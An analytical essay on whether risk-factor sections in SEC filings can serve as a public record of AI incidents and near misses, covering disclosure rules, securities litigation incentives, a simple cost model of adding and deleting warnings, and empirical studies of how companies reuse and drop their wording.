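# Can the risk-factor sections of annual company filings serve as a record of AI incidents and near misses?

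## What is a risk-factor section, and what would a record of AI incidents need?

A risk-factor section is the part of a company filing that lists what could go wrong for the company and its shareholders. Companies whose shares trade on US markets send these filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates those markets, and the larger ones must include a risk-factor section every year. Each risk factor is a single warning with its own heading and usually a few paragraphs of explanation. The warnings cover anything from interest rates to earthquakes and, in recent years, artificial intelligence. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports and found that 4% of companies named AI as a risk in their reports for 2020 and 43% did so for 2024. Among the S&P 500, an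 index of large US companies, the share reached 72% in 2025, according to *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors*, a guide by the law firm White & Case.

Companies write risk-factor sections for investors, but the sections have properties we would also want in a record of the harm that AI systems cause or nearly cause. They are public and dated, the law requires many companies to produce them, and a company that misleads readers in one can end up in court.

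### The forms and the archive

A company first writes risk factors when it prepares to sell shares to the public. It files a registration statement, normally on Form S-1. *Risk Factors*, a guide by the law firm Cooley for companies going public, lists risk factors among the required contents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a registration statement in October 2026 that devoted 90 pages to risk (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

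Once public, the company files an annual report on Form 10-K, which has numbered items in a fixed order. Item 1 describes the business, and Item 1A contains the risk factors, which average about 13 pages in recent filings by Fortune 500 companies. The company also files a shorter report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of the year. The 10-Q need not repeat the risk factors, but it must include any material changes to them, according to the practice notes from Lexis Practice Advisor.

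These filings go into EDGAR, the SEC's public archive, which keeps every past filing. Anyone can compare a company's warnings from 2019 with those from 2026 and see which sentences the company added, reworded or dropped. Software can also do this work. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues extended an existing program that downloads filings from EDGAR and splits them into their numbered items, then searched about 7,000 filings a year for AI terms. In a hand check of 385 matches, only two were unrelated to AI.

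### What a company has to write

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements, governs risk-factor sections. It requires a company to discuss the "material factors" that make an investment in it "speculative or risky", according to the text reproduced in FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors*. A factor is material, roughly, if it is likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision. The company must write in plain English, give each risk its own subheading, and explain concisely how the risk affects the company or its securities.

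This wording does not list topics that companies must cover. When the SEC last revised Item 105, in 2020, one commenter asked it to make cybersecurity risk a required topic, but the agency declined, preferring to let companies apply the general principle. The item doesn't single out AI either, so a company's managers decide whether to include it. The item also requires companies to explain how a risk affects them. If a faulty system injures someone, the injury therefore appears in the risk factors as a possible lawsuit, fine or loss of customers. A company could comply fully with Item 105 and still leave out an injury that had no financial effect on it.

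The SEC first published guidance on risk factors in 1964, but for the next four decades they appeared mainly in the documents that companies issue when selling securities. In 2005, as part of a package of changes called Securities Offering Reform, the SEC began requiring them in annual reports by adding Item 1A to Form 10-K, effective for fiscal years ending on or after 1 December 2005. It also required quarterly updates. A company that has been public throughout therefore has about twenty annual versions to compare, and most of them predate the present wave of AI products, which makes them useful as a baseline.

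By 2020 the sections had grown long and repetitive, and the SEC tried to discipline them:

- Companies must now disclose "material" factors, where the rule had previously called for the "most significant" ones.
- They must group their risk factors under relevant headings.
- If the section runs past 15 pages, they must put a summary of no more than two pages near the front. SEC staff estimated that about 40% of filers would cross that line.
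- The SEC discourages generic risks, meaning those that could apply to any company. A company that includes them anyway must place them last, under the caption "General Risk Factors".

Some commenters thought the change to "material" would barely reduce the volume of disclosure, and one predicted that companies would caption most or all of their generic risks as specific ones. Complaints have continued. White & Case quotes the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, as saying that cautious firms "dump in the kitchen sink". The caption for generic risks is still somewhat useful to anyone looking for incidents, because a company that puts its AI warning there has conceded that any other business could have given the same warning.

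The rules may change. In January 2026 the SEC announced that it planned to reform all of Regulation S-K to cut immaterial disclosure (Taft, *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements*, 2026).

### Who is exempt

Private companies don't have to publish risk factors. The reporting duty applies to companies that list securities on an exchange, have a widely held class of shares, or have completed a registered public offering. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was private for its first five years, so it had no annual report to file, regardless of how its models behaved.

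A "smaller reporting company" is exempt too, and may leave risk factors out of both its 10-K and its 10-Qs. Whether a company qualifies depends mainly on its public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. The float must be under $250 million, or under $700 million if annual revenue is under $100 million. The SEC estimates that about 44% of reporting companies currently qualify. *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Gibson Dunn, notes that many of them write risk factors anyway because the warnings may help them in litigation. Most foreign companies with US listings file a different annual report, Form 20-F, which also has a risk-factor section but fewer rules on how to arrange it.

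The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a rule proposed in May 2026, would extend the exemption to every company with a float under $2 billion, bringing in about 81% of reporting companies. George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a comment letter (Georgiev (2026)) that this would turn limited disclosure from a temporary help for newcomers into the permanent default.

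The change looks modest in money terms, since those companies make up only 6.5% of total public float. The clause that matters more for AI would give every newly public company, whatever its size, the exemption for at least five years. If the SEC adopts the rule in that form, an AI developer that lists its shares in late 2026 could publish one long set of risk factors in its Form S-1 and then none in its annual reports until the early 2030s. It could still include them voluntarily, and it would need them again for a later registered offering. In the same document, the SEC asked whether the very largest newly public companies need the full five years.

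### Incidents, near misses and hazards

A record of AI incidents needs a definition of what goes in it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which many governments look to for common terms in AI policy, published one in 2024. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

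The OECD's concept of a hazard includes near misses, in which something went wrong but luck or an alert person prevented the harm. It also includes flaws that nobody has yet triggered.

One well-known case shows the difference between an incident, a hazard and a near miss. The incident occurred in March 2018, when a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators later found that the software's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. That flaw was a hazard from the day cars with the software went onto the road. If the safety operator had been watching the road and braked in time, the same failure would have been a near miss, and quite possibly nobody outside the company would have heard of it. Uber was still a private company in 2018, so it did not have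 to file a Form 10-K, where the death might have appeared.

### The proposal, and six tests for it

The argument for using the filings is that companies must disclose their material risks and face liability if they mislead investors, so they have a reason to mention a danger once they know of it. They also seldom remove a warning once they have added it. If a company's AI product harms someone, a new warning should therefore appear in the next filing or two and remain in later ones. A reader could then go through the filings in order, date each warning, and see where AI harm has been accumulating.

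An AI warning in a risk-factor section is weak evidence that the company had an AI incident. A company may add a warning because its own system failed, but also because a competitor's did, a legislature passed a law, or its lawyers circulated a memo. Figures from Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that these other causes account for many of the warnings. The share of companies with an AI risk factor grew about sevenfold between the reports for 2022 and those for 2024. In 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the description of their business. It is unlikely that a quarter of US public companies had accidents with a technology they left out of that description, so general attention to AI is a better explanation.

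To serve as a record of AI incidents, the filings seem to need six properties: coverage, specificity, timeliness, permanence, comparability between firms, and some check on truthfulness. The argument above partly addresses three of these. Mandatory disclosure helps with coverage, legal liability helps with truthfulness, and companies' reluctance to delete disclosures helps with permanence. The argument doesn't address specificity, timeliness or comparability, and the filings could fail as a record on any one of these.

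Coverage is the share of relevant events that the record could contain if every company reported everything it was required to. The gaps are concentrated among private developers and small firms, and under the 2026 proposal they would extend to newly listed firms, so they matter more than random gaps would. Some of a private developer's failures could still appear in its customers' filings, because a public bank or hospital chain that uses the developer's model has its own duty to report.

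Even a complete set of filings would not work as an incident record unless readers could tell which events the warnings refer to. Each warning would have to identify the kind of system, what it did, roughly when, and who was harmed. "Our AI tools may produce inaccurate results" could apply to a bank, a hospital or a games studio, and a reader cannot match it to an event or tell whether it refers to one event or fifty. Companies also write little about AI risk. In the reports for 2024, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues counted an average of 2.7 distinct sentences on the subject per company, and they found many of the disclosures generic.

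Timeliness matters because other companies can only avoid a failure they have heard about. Risk factors must be current to the day of filing, not just to the end of the financial year, as White & Case reminds its clients, so the delay comes from the gaps between filings. A large company on a calendar year has until about 9 November to file its third-quarter 10-Q and until about 1 March to file its 10-K. If one of its systems causes harm the day after the November filing, the company can leave the incident out of its risk factors for about sixteen weeks without missing a deadline. In May 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies report half-yearly instead of quarterly, which would extend the longest gap to around six months. These delays are tolerable for studying trends, but too long for warning anyone about a fault that is still spreading.

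EDGAR preserves old filings whatever the company does later, so a deleted warning is never lost, and anyone who compares two years' filings can see the deletion. But the company decides whether a warning stays in its current filing. If companies hardly ever delete warnings, a reader can treat the latest filing as a rough running total, but a warning in a 2026 filing is then poor evidence that the danger still exists. If they delete freely, the latest filing is a better guide to present risks but a less complete record of past ones. White & Case advise companies to remove risks that no longer present material concerns. A company that followed this advice strictly would remove old warnings that a historian of incidents would want to find in one place.

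Risk-factor sections are hard to compare across companies. If one company prints six AI warnings and another prints one, the first may have had more accidents, or it may have had more cautious lawyers. Item 105 doesn't settle which, because each company chooses its own headings, level of detail and order. According to White & Case, ranking risks by size is good practice but not compulsory. Companies also don't have to state how widely they use AI, and without that information nobody can turn a count of incidents into a rate. A ranking of companies based on such a record would be biased against those that disclosed most.

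The check on truthfulness matters most when only the company knows what happened, as is usual with a near miss. Filings have an advantage here over blog posts and voluntary databases, because a false or incomplete filing can lead to SEC enforcement, shareholder suits and, in bad cases, criminal charges. The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in its 2024 fiscal year. But these penalties come only after someone discovers the omission. The company's auditor examines its financial statements, not its engineers' incident logs. SEC staff who review a filing can question its wording and compare it with the company's other public statements, but the comparison can't reveal an event that left no public trace.

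## Why would a company disclose a risk early and then leave it in?

A company does this mainly because its shareholders might sue. When a share price falls on bad news, people who bought shortly before often argue in court that the company misled them about what could go wrong. A warning is an easy defence, but only if the company published it before the bad news. Removing the warning from later filings would carry some risk and bring little benefit.

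### What shareholders can sue over

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, applies to almost anything a public company tells investors, from an annual report to a remark on an earnings call. It forbids false statements of material fact, and it forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes something the company did say misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the rule. Shareholders who sue under it must show, among other things, that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that the deception caused their loss.

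Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers registration statements, is harsher. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. They can also sue if the company left out a material fact that SEC rules required, so a missing risk factor can be a violation in itself. Many established companies sell further securities under a registration statement that incorporates their latest 10-K, which brings its risk factors under Section 11 too.

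These provisions compensate investors, not the people an AI system injures. The size of a claim depends on how far the share price fell and how many people bought shares at the higher price, so shareholders have no claim over a fatal accident that doesn't lower the price.

### What a warning protects

In 1995 Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act because it worried that shareholder suits were discouraging managers from talking about the future. The act created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as revenue forecasts and plans for new products. A company isn't liable for such a statement if it labels the statement as forward-looking and attaches "meaningful cautionary statements" about the important factors that could change the results. It also isn't liable if the statement was immaterial, or if the plaintiff can't prove that the executives responsible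 knew it was false.

Suppose a company sells an AI tool that schedules operations for hospitals, and it forecasts that revenue from the tool will double. The tool then fails, hospitals cancel their contracts and the company's share price falls. Shareholders sue over the forecast. If the company properly labelled the forecast as a forecast and warned that errors in the tool could lose it customers, a judge can dismiss the claim at the outset, usually without asking what the executives knew. Without an adequate warning, the case may go on to discovery, where plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which could include the company's incident logs. A good warning may therefore keep the best evidence about an incident out of court.

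An executive who makes a forecast on an earnings call can refer listeners to warnings in a readily available written document, and any SEC filing qualifies. One set of risk factors in a 10-K can therefore protect the forecasts in a year of calls and press releases. Managers seem to value this protection. A research summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) compares companies that wrote risk factors before the SEC required them in 2005 with companies that began only then. The companies that began in 2005 then made more forward-looking statements, which the researchers attribute to managers seeing less danger of a lawsuit.

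The safe harbour applies only to private suits, so the SEC can still bring its own case. It doesn't cover statements about the past or present, so if a company falsely claims that its system has never injured anyone, a warning elsewhere in the filing won't bring that claim within the safe harbour. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. The 1995 act added a matching provision to the Securities Act, *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, with the same exclusion. An AI developer going public in 2026 therefore can't use the safe harbour for the forecasts in its registration statement, even though it faces the stricter liability of Section 11 there.

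It can still turn to an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution". Under it, a court asks whether the warnings around a forecast were strong enough that no reasonable investor would have relied on the forecast alone. In a well-known 1993 case, people who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino sued over a prospectus that expressed the belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. The appeals court upheld the dismissal because the same prospectus had warned at length that it might not. This doctrine probably helps explain why registration statements contain so many warnings, including the 90 pages in Anthropic's.

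### Do courts and the SEC penalise long, vague warnings?

Officially, vague warnings aren't enough to protect a company. The congressional report on the 1995 act ruled out boilerplate, and Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, a law firm note, calls it well settled that warnings that would fit any issuer give too little protection. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), a federal appeals court objected to the idea that warnings could stay fixed while a company's risks changed. If judges consistently enforced these standards, companies would benefit from describing what had changed each year, and their filings would be more useful to anyone looking for incidents.

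Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, found that courts and the SEC were less likely to fault risk factors that were longer and more boilerplate.

In the paper's 2018 working version, the researchers analysed 144 lawsuits over forward-looking statements. In each, a judge ruling between 2006 and 2015 on the company's request to dismiss the suit had explicitly assessed the company's warnings. The researchers measured length by word count, and specificity with software that counts names of people, organisations and places, along with dates, sums of money and other figures. They compared each company with its closest peer in the same industry. Going from the first to the third quartile of length lowered the probability that a judge would find the warnings inadequate by 7.6%, and the same move towards vaguer language lowered it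 by 13.7%. The length result became statistically weaker once the researchers controlled for the topics covered, but the vagueness result held up.

Most of the vagueness effect came from proper nouns. Warnings that named fewer people, organisations and places did better in court, but an incident record needs those names.

Legal protection may explain why companies disclose risks early and leave them in. A warning that "errors in our AI systems could harm our business" covers far more outcomes than one about a single tool misreading one kind of scan. Some judges also took length as a sign of substance. One judge who dismissed a suit against Motorola remarked that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages. At least one judge approved a company's wording because it was almost identical to wording that a higher court had already accepted. According to the 2021 article, other companies in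 the industry borrow wording more often after a court has found it adequate. They also lengthen their own sections in response to rulings, so a new warning may result from another company's lawsuit.

SEC staff send companies letters when they see a deficiency in a filing. The working version examines 200 of the letters about risk factors. The staff asked the company to add a risk factor in 57 of them and to remove one in only 7. Their most common complaint was a lack of specificity. But companies whose wording resembled that of their industry peers were slightly less likely to get a letter at all. The difference was about half a percent across the middle half of companies, too small to influence how companies write their filings.

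I would not lean on the court figures as proof that vagueness wins cases.

The sample contains only companies that shareholders had already sued, and the paper acknowledges that long, vague warnings may be better in some way it didn't measure. Still, a lawyer who read the same rulings would find little reason to put names and dates in a risk factor.

### A model of adding and deleting

A small model shows why a company might add a warning readily and then hesitate to delete it. Suppose that managers review the warning once a year and compare their costs for the year ahead. The model has five quantities:

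- c is the yearly cost of carrying the warning, such as legal review and some unease among investors.
- a is the extra cost of adding it for the first time, which includes drafting, internal argument and questions from analysts.
- d is the extra cost of being seen to delete it. Someone has to confirm that the risk has gone, and if the harm then happens, plaintiffs will point to the deletion.
- p is the chance that the harm happens during the year.
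- L is the extra loss if the harm happens and the company has not warned of it, mostly legal fees and settlements. It excludes the costs that the company would bear even with a warning in place.

A company without the warning expects to lose pL if it stays silent and pays c + a if it adds the warning, so it adds the warning when pL exceeds c + a. A company that already has the warning pays c to keep it. Deleting it costs d now and exposes the company to an expected loss of pL, so the company deletes it only when pL is less than c − d.

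In an invented example, c = $50,000, a = $150,000, d = $30,000 and L = $40 million. The company adds the warning when p rises above $200,000 / $40 million, or 0.5%. It deletes the warning only when p falls below $20,000 / $40 million, or 0.05%. Between those two values, it does whatever it did last year. The table shows what the company does over five invented years.

| Year | Chance of harm (p) | Expected loss without a warning (pL) | What the company does |
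|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | $40,000 | Stays silent |
| 2 | 0.6% | $240,000 | Adds the warning |
| 3 | 0.3% | $120,000 | Keeps it |
| 4 | 0.1% | $40,000 | Keeps it |
| 5 | 0.04% | $16,000 | Deletes it |

The chance of harm is the same in years 1 and 4, but the filing contains a warning only in year 4. This ratchet comes entirely from a and d. If both were zero, the company would add and delete the warning at the same point, 0.125%. If d were larger than c, the company would never delete the warning, even after the danger had disappeared.

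The company also discloses early, adding the warning when the harm still has only a 1 in 200 chance of happening that year, because L is so much larger than the cost of a few paragraphs.

The one-year horizon exaggerates the gap between the two thresholds. A company that expects p to stay constant for five years can spread its one-off costs over all five, so it adds the warning when p is above 0.2% and deletes it when p falls below 0.11%. Uncertainty about p widens the gap, because a company that deletes a warning and later needs it back must pay the cost of adding it, a, a second time. The exact thresholds are specific to this example, but some gap remains as long as adding and deleting cost anything.

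A reader of a filing written on this basis can infer from a new warning that managers thought p had crossed the threshold, but not why they thought so. If the filing already includes the warning, the company could have ten incidents in a row without changing the text.

A company also gains more from broad wording than from specific wording. Suppose it faces ten different AI harms, each with a 0.1% chance and an L of $40 million. Each separate warning would save $40,000 in expected losses and cost $200,000 in its first year, so the company would write none of them. One broad warning covering all ten would save about $400,000 for the same $200,000. The company would publish that warning, but readers couldn't tell which harm the managers had in mind.

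In the model, a company gains nothing by naming an event. A warning protects the company if a harm it covers happens later, and describing a past harm doesn't extend that protection. Any pressure to name past events has to come from outside the model, chiefly from courts that object when a company presents a past harm as a mere possibility.

The thresholds also depend on the company's size. With L at $400 million and the other costs unchanged, the company would add the warning at 0.05%, a tenth of the earlier figure. Two companies running the same AI system with the same failure rate could therefore differ in whether they mention it because one has more shareholders' money at stake.

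### Does the risk of a lawsuit change what companies write?

The model predicts that companies at greater risk of being sued will warn more, and that warnings will grow when the risk rises but shrink less when it falls. Nelson and Pritchard (2014) tested both predictions in *Carrot or Stick?*, using annual reports from 1996 to 2010. They estimated each company's chance of facing a securities class action, then drew random samples of 181 high-risk and 112 low-risk companies. Risk factors in annual reports were voluntary for most of that period, so the comparison shows what companies did when only the safe harbour encouraged them to include risk factors.

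The median high-risk company wrote 265 words of risk factors in 1996 and 6,602 in 2010. The median low-risk company never exceeded 600 words while disclosure was voluntary. It wrote far more once the SEC made risk factors mandatory, but typically still less than half as much as the high-risk companies.

High-risk and low-risk companies both reused most of their text from year to year. Nelson and Pritchard calculated what share of the three-word sequences found in either of two consecutive years appeared in both. The median was about 0.61 for high-risk companies and 0.77 for low-risk ones, compared with roughly 0.01 for pairs of different companies. They say companies ordinarily paste in last year's section and revise it for new developments, so a warning stays in by default.

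Their evidence is consistent with the ratchet but isn't strong. Companies wrote significantly more when their estimated lawsuit risk rose, and made no significant cut when it fell. The increase came from the high-risk group, but within that group alone it wasn't significant at the usual 5% level, either in the voluntary period (p = 0.06) or afterwards (p = 0.12). Finding no significant cut also doesn't show that companies make none. And the study counted words, so a company could have dropped one warning and lengthened another without changing the total. Counting deletions of individual warnings would be a better test.

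Nelson and Pritchard suggest a sensible limit on the ratchet. They expect companies to keep a warning until it becomes obviously irrelevant, as warnings about the "Year 2000" computer bug did after 2000. In the model, c rises once a warning starts to make the whole section look neglected.

If lawsuits drive the length of these sections, a change in liability should change the sections too. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, made this argument in February 2026. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) reports that he called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers", and Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) reports that he blamed "hindsight litigation". Corporate Compliance Insights reports that he suggested a new safe harbour for companies that fail to disclose the effects of publicised events likely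 to affect most companies. That would lower L for widely shared risks but not for risks particular to one company. This could help someone searching for AI incidents, since fewer companies would add an AI warning just because AI was in the news.

The stock exchange operator Nasdaq wants the SEC's rules to state that risk factors are forward-looking only, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. This would make the filings less useful as a record of incidents, because companies could then argue that a risk factor implies nothing about whether the harm has already occurred.

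### Reasons to hold back

Investors may react badly to a warning. Studies reviewed in the working version of Cazier and colleagues' paper link longer risk factors to more volatile share prices and a higher cost of capital, and more specific risk factors to stronger market reactions. Some of this must be because riskier companies have more to warn about. But a manager who believes a detailed warning will move the share price has a reason to write a general one.

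Customers and competitors read filings too. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic tools might avoid the one whose maker describes a misdiagnosis, even if the other maker has had just as many and disclosed none of them. The problem is acute for an AI developer that sells its models partly on their safety. Nelson and Pritchard add that admitting a weakness can also damage a manager's career.

A warning can also help the plaintiffs. According to *The Risk in Disclosing Risk Factors*, some courts have read a warning about a future risk as implying that the risk has not yet materialised. The more precisely a company describes a danger, the easier it is to argue that its managers knew about it. But *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019), a law review article, finds that boilerplate in offering documents can also cost issuers money and attract lawsuits. Its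 preferred explanation is that issuers willing to accept those consequences use boilerplate to obscure sensitive information or cut short their own investigations.

These pressures mostly discourage specific warnings. A company can avoid much of the pressure by publishing a vague warning, so the likelier result is less detail rather than no warning.

### Bad news that will come out anyway

Accounting researchers have studied a similar choice for decades: whether managers who know that earnings will disappoint should say so before the scheduled announcement. The classic paper is Skinner's *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994). According to Billings, an accounting researcher at New York University, it found that 25% of companies facing large negative earnings news warned investors voluntarily, while only 6% of those with large positive news announced it early. Skinner attributed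 the difference to fear of legal liability.

Disclosing a risk early reduces the number of shareholders who can claim that the company misled them, because those shareholders are the ones who bought after managers learned the bad news and before the public did. Early disclosure also starts the time limit for suing, as National Law Review's *Does Voluntary Disclosure Reduce Or Increase Litigation Risk?* (2019) points out, though it gives plaintiffs a new statement to attack.

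Whether early disclosure works is less clear. Skinner's follow-up, *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits* (1997), found that early disclosures were more common in quarters that led to lawsuits, but managers have the most reason to speak early when the news is worst, and the worst news attracts suits anyway. After allowing for the size of the likely damages, Skinner found some evidence that earlier disclosure went with smaller settlements. Later work by Dain Donelson and co-authors was more favourable to early disclosure. According to IR Impact's *IR Papers* (2011), they found that companies which waited until the last weeks of a quarter to warn of poor earnings were 45 times more likely to face a shareholder suit than those which warned in the first weeks. A factor that large probably reflects differences between the companies as well as the delay. Nelson and Pritchard also cite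 a 2009 study in which companies disclosed less after shareholders sued them, which suggests that lawsuits discourage disclosure.

These findings may not fully apply to AI incidents. Earnings news always comes out, so a manager can hide a bad quarter for a few weeks at most, but a company may never have to reveal a near miss. Even an injury can stay private if the victim settles quietly or never learns that an AI system was involved.

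Suppose outsiders would learn of only one in five harms of a given kind. The expected loss from silence falls to a fifth, so with the earlier figures the company adds a warning only when p exceeds 2.5%, not 0.5%. If managers were sure nobody would ever find out, they would have no legal reason to add the warning at any value of p.

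## How often are risk factors really deleted?

Companies delete risk factors more often than the ratchet suggests, although they reuse most of their wording from one year to the next. Some replace a large part of their list in a single year.

How much this matters to someone looking for AI incidents depends on what the company keeps. It may keep a topic, such as errors in its AI products, but change the wording; it may repeat the same sentences; or it may keep a named event, including which system failed, where and when. An incident record needs the named events, but the main studies of persistence measured wording and headings.

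### How much wording do companies reuse?

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, studied 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 companies, covering 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. To measure reuse, they classed a sentence as "sticky" if it contained an eight-word phrase that also appeared in the same company's previous report. Sticky sentences made up 67% of the words in the median report. Sticky text roughly tripled over the period while total length doubled, so reused text took up a larger share of the report.

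They also sorted the text by topic, using software that groups words which tend to occur together. Of the 150 topics, three accounted for virtually all of the growth in length: risk factors, internal controls (a company's checks on its own accounts) and fair value (estimates of what its assets are worth). Text about risk factors was relatively unspecific and relatively likely to carry over from one year to the next, so the figure for the warnings themselves is probably a little above 67%.

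This is good evidence that companies reuse text, but weaker evidence that they keep the details. A sentence counts as sticky if it shares a single eight-word phrase with the previous year's report, so a company could delete a date and the name of a hospital from it without changing its status. About a third of the median report had no such phrase in common with the year before, so companies could have deleted many details. Dyer and colleagues also found that names, dates, amounts and other specific terms fell by about 0.7 per 1,000 words each year, compared with an average of about 52 over the whole period, after controlling for company size, losses and similar factors. That doesn't prove that companies were deleting names, because adding vague paragraphs also lowers the rate.

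### How many risk factors disappear?

Comparing headings from year to year is a more direct test. In *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium*, Lyle, Riedl and Siano (2021) extracted the heading of each risk factor from 10-Ks filed between 2006 and 2019. Their software compared each company's headings with those from a year earlier and treated two headings as the same if they were more than 85% similar. A risk factor with no match in the new filing counted as removed. The researchers checked 200 of the software's decisions by hand and found 99% correct.

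The average filing had 32 risk factors. In the fifth of filings with the most turnover, companies had added or removed an average of 15.8 since the previous year, compared with fewer than one in the fifth with the least. The paper sums additions and removals, so we don't know how many of the 15.8 were removals. For example, a company that only added risk factors would have lengthened its list by about half in one year, while a company whose list grew by four would have added about ten and removed about six.

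The number of risk factors per company rose steeply between 2006 and 2019, so additions outnumbered removals overall. This is consistent with the view that risk factors accumulate, but removals were rare only at the companies that changed their risk factors least.

The oil company Chevron was among those that changed their lists little. It listed six risk factors in 2009, seven in 2010 and eight in 2011, and removed none. In the one it added in 2011, Chevron warned that its operations had "inherent risks and hazards". In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, had exploded and killed 11 workers. Chevron may well have added the warning because of BP's accident, but the warning's heading doesn't name any event.

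Gaulin (2019) disagrees with the ratchet most directly. The working paper *Risk Fact or Fiction* also follows individual risk factors, and finds that managers time both additions and removals to match when they expect bad outcomes. They remove stale warnings "on a timely basis", which Gaulin considers inconsistent with mere copying and pasting. The paper does support one part of the legal explanation for long risk-factor sections. After private lawsuits, companies changed their disclosures as if to use them as a shield, and the effect lasted several years. After enforcement by public agencies, companies didn't increase the number of risk factors on balance, but they used more specific language and more numbers.

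The cost model in the previous section allows for prompt removal if deleting a warning costs little or if the danger ends abruptly. Many business risks end abruptly. A merger closes, a loan falls due or a court decides a case, and the warning is clearly out of date. A company that keeps selling an AI product never reaches a date when errors stop being possible, so its AI warnings will probably last longer than the average risk factor.

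The SEC's 2020 amendments, meant to shorten these sections, provide another test. In *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier*, a joint project of Deloitte and the USC Marshall School of Business, Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi followed 434 S&P 500 companies through four annual reports under the new rules.

| Annual report | Average pages of risk factors | Average number of risk factors |
|---|---|---|
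| Before the amendments | 12.2 | just under 31 |
| First year after | 13.3 | just over 31 |
| Second year | 13.6 | just under 31.4 |
| Third year | 13.6 | 31.5 |
| Fourth year | 13.7 | 31.5 |

The average in the table stayed at 31.5 risk factors in the fourth year, even though 28% of the companies, or about 120, added at least one. The other companies must therefore have cut roughly as many as these companies added, allowing for rounding. Some may have done so by merging two warnings into one, possibly keeping all the text. The averages also don't show whether a company replaced five old risk factors with five new ones.

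Even so, a topic can stay in the filings after its cause has ended. The fourth-year reports came out between November 2023 and April 2024, after the World Health Organization had declared the COVID-19 emergency over. Kingsley and colleagues found that COVID-19 was still among the most common subjects under the "General Risk Factors" heading.

### What can a change in wording reveal?

Changes in wording often come before bad news. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) compared companies' 10-Ks and 10-Qs from 1995 to 2014 with their filings for the same period a year earlier. They scored how similar the two texts were, sorted companies into five groups by score, and followed their share prices. Shares in the companies that changed their text least outperformed shares in those that changed it most by as much as 0.58% a month.

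When the researchers compared only the risk-factor sections, the gap reached 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year. They call their results for individual sections suggestive rather than definitive, because these varied with the method. Share prices hardly reacted when the filings came out, but moved over the following months as the news emerged.

The researchers classified 86% of the changes as negative in tone, but they counted additions, deletions and rewordings together. Their results are therefore not evidence that a deleted AI warning is good news or a sign of concealment.

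One of their examples resembles an AI incident. Baxter International made an infusion pump called Colleague, which delivers drugs and fluids to patients. In its 10-K for 2008, Baxter said it might face "additional charges" over the pump. In its next 10-K, filed in February 2010, it changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments" and mentioned the pump almost three times as often. In May 2010, it agreed with US regulators to recall the pumps because of problems that included battery failures and software errors. Baxter's share price had not reacted to the February filing, but it fell more than 20% in the two weeks around the news reports.

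The useful information was in the words Baxter added to its warning about the pump. A reader who checked only whether the filing contained a warning would have missed it, because the previous year's filing had one too.

### How can an event fade while its heading stays?

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the AI tool in the earlier example, which schedules operations for hospitals, fails in March 2027. The company keeps the same heading for three years, "Errors in our AI products could harm our business", but edits the sentence below it.

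| Annual report for | Sentence under the heading | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Errors in our scheduling tool have delayed operations at customer hospitals, including 212 operations at two Ohio hospitals in March 2027. | The system, the harm, its size, the place and the month |
| 2028 | Errors in our scheduling tool have delayed operations at customer hospitals in the past. | The system and the kind of harm |
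| 2029 | Errors in our scheduling tool could delay operations at customer hospitals. | A possible harm |

The topic and much of the wording remain in all three years, but the event is mentioned only in the first. Software that compares headings, as Lyle and colleagues' does, would find no change. Dyer and colleagues' method would count the 2028 sentence as sticky because it shares eleven consecutive words with the 2027 one.

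Jaccard similarity, one of the measures in *Lazy Prices*, is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. For the 2027 and 2028 sentences alone, it is 11/19, or 0.58, which is low enough to attract attention. But if the whole section contains 2,000 distinct words and the company changes nothing else, the section's score stays above 0.99. A researcher who ranked companies by overall similarity would put this one among those that had barely changed.

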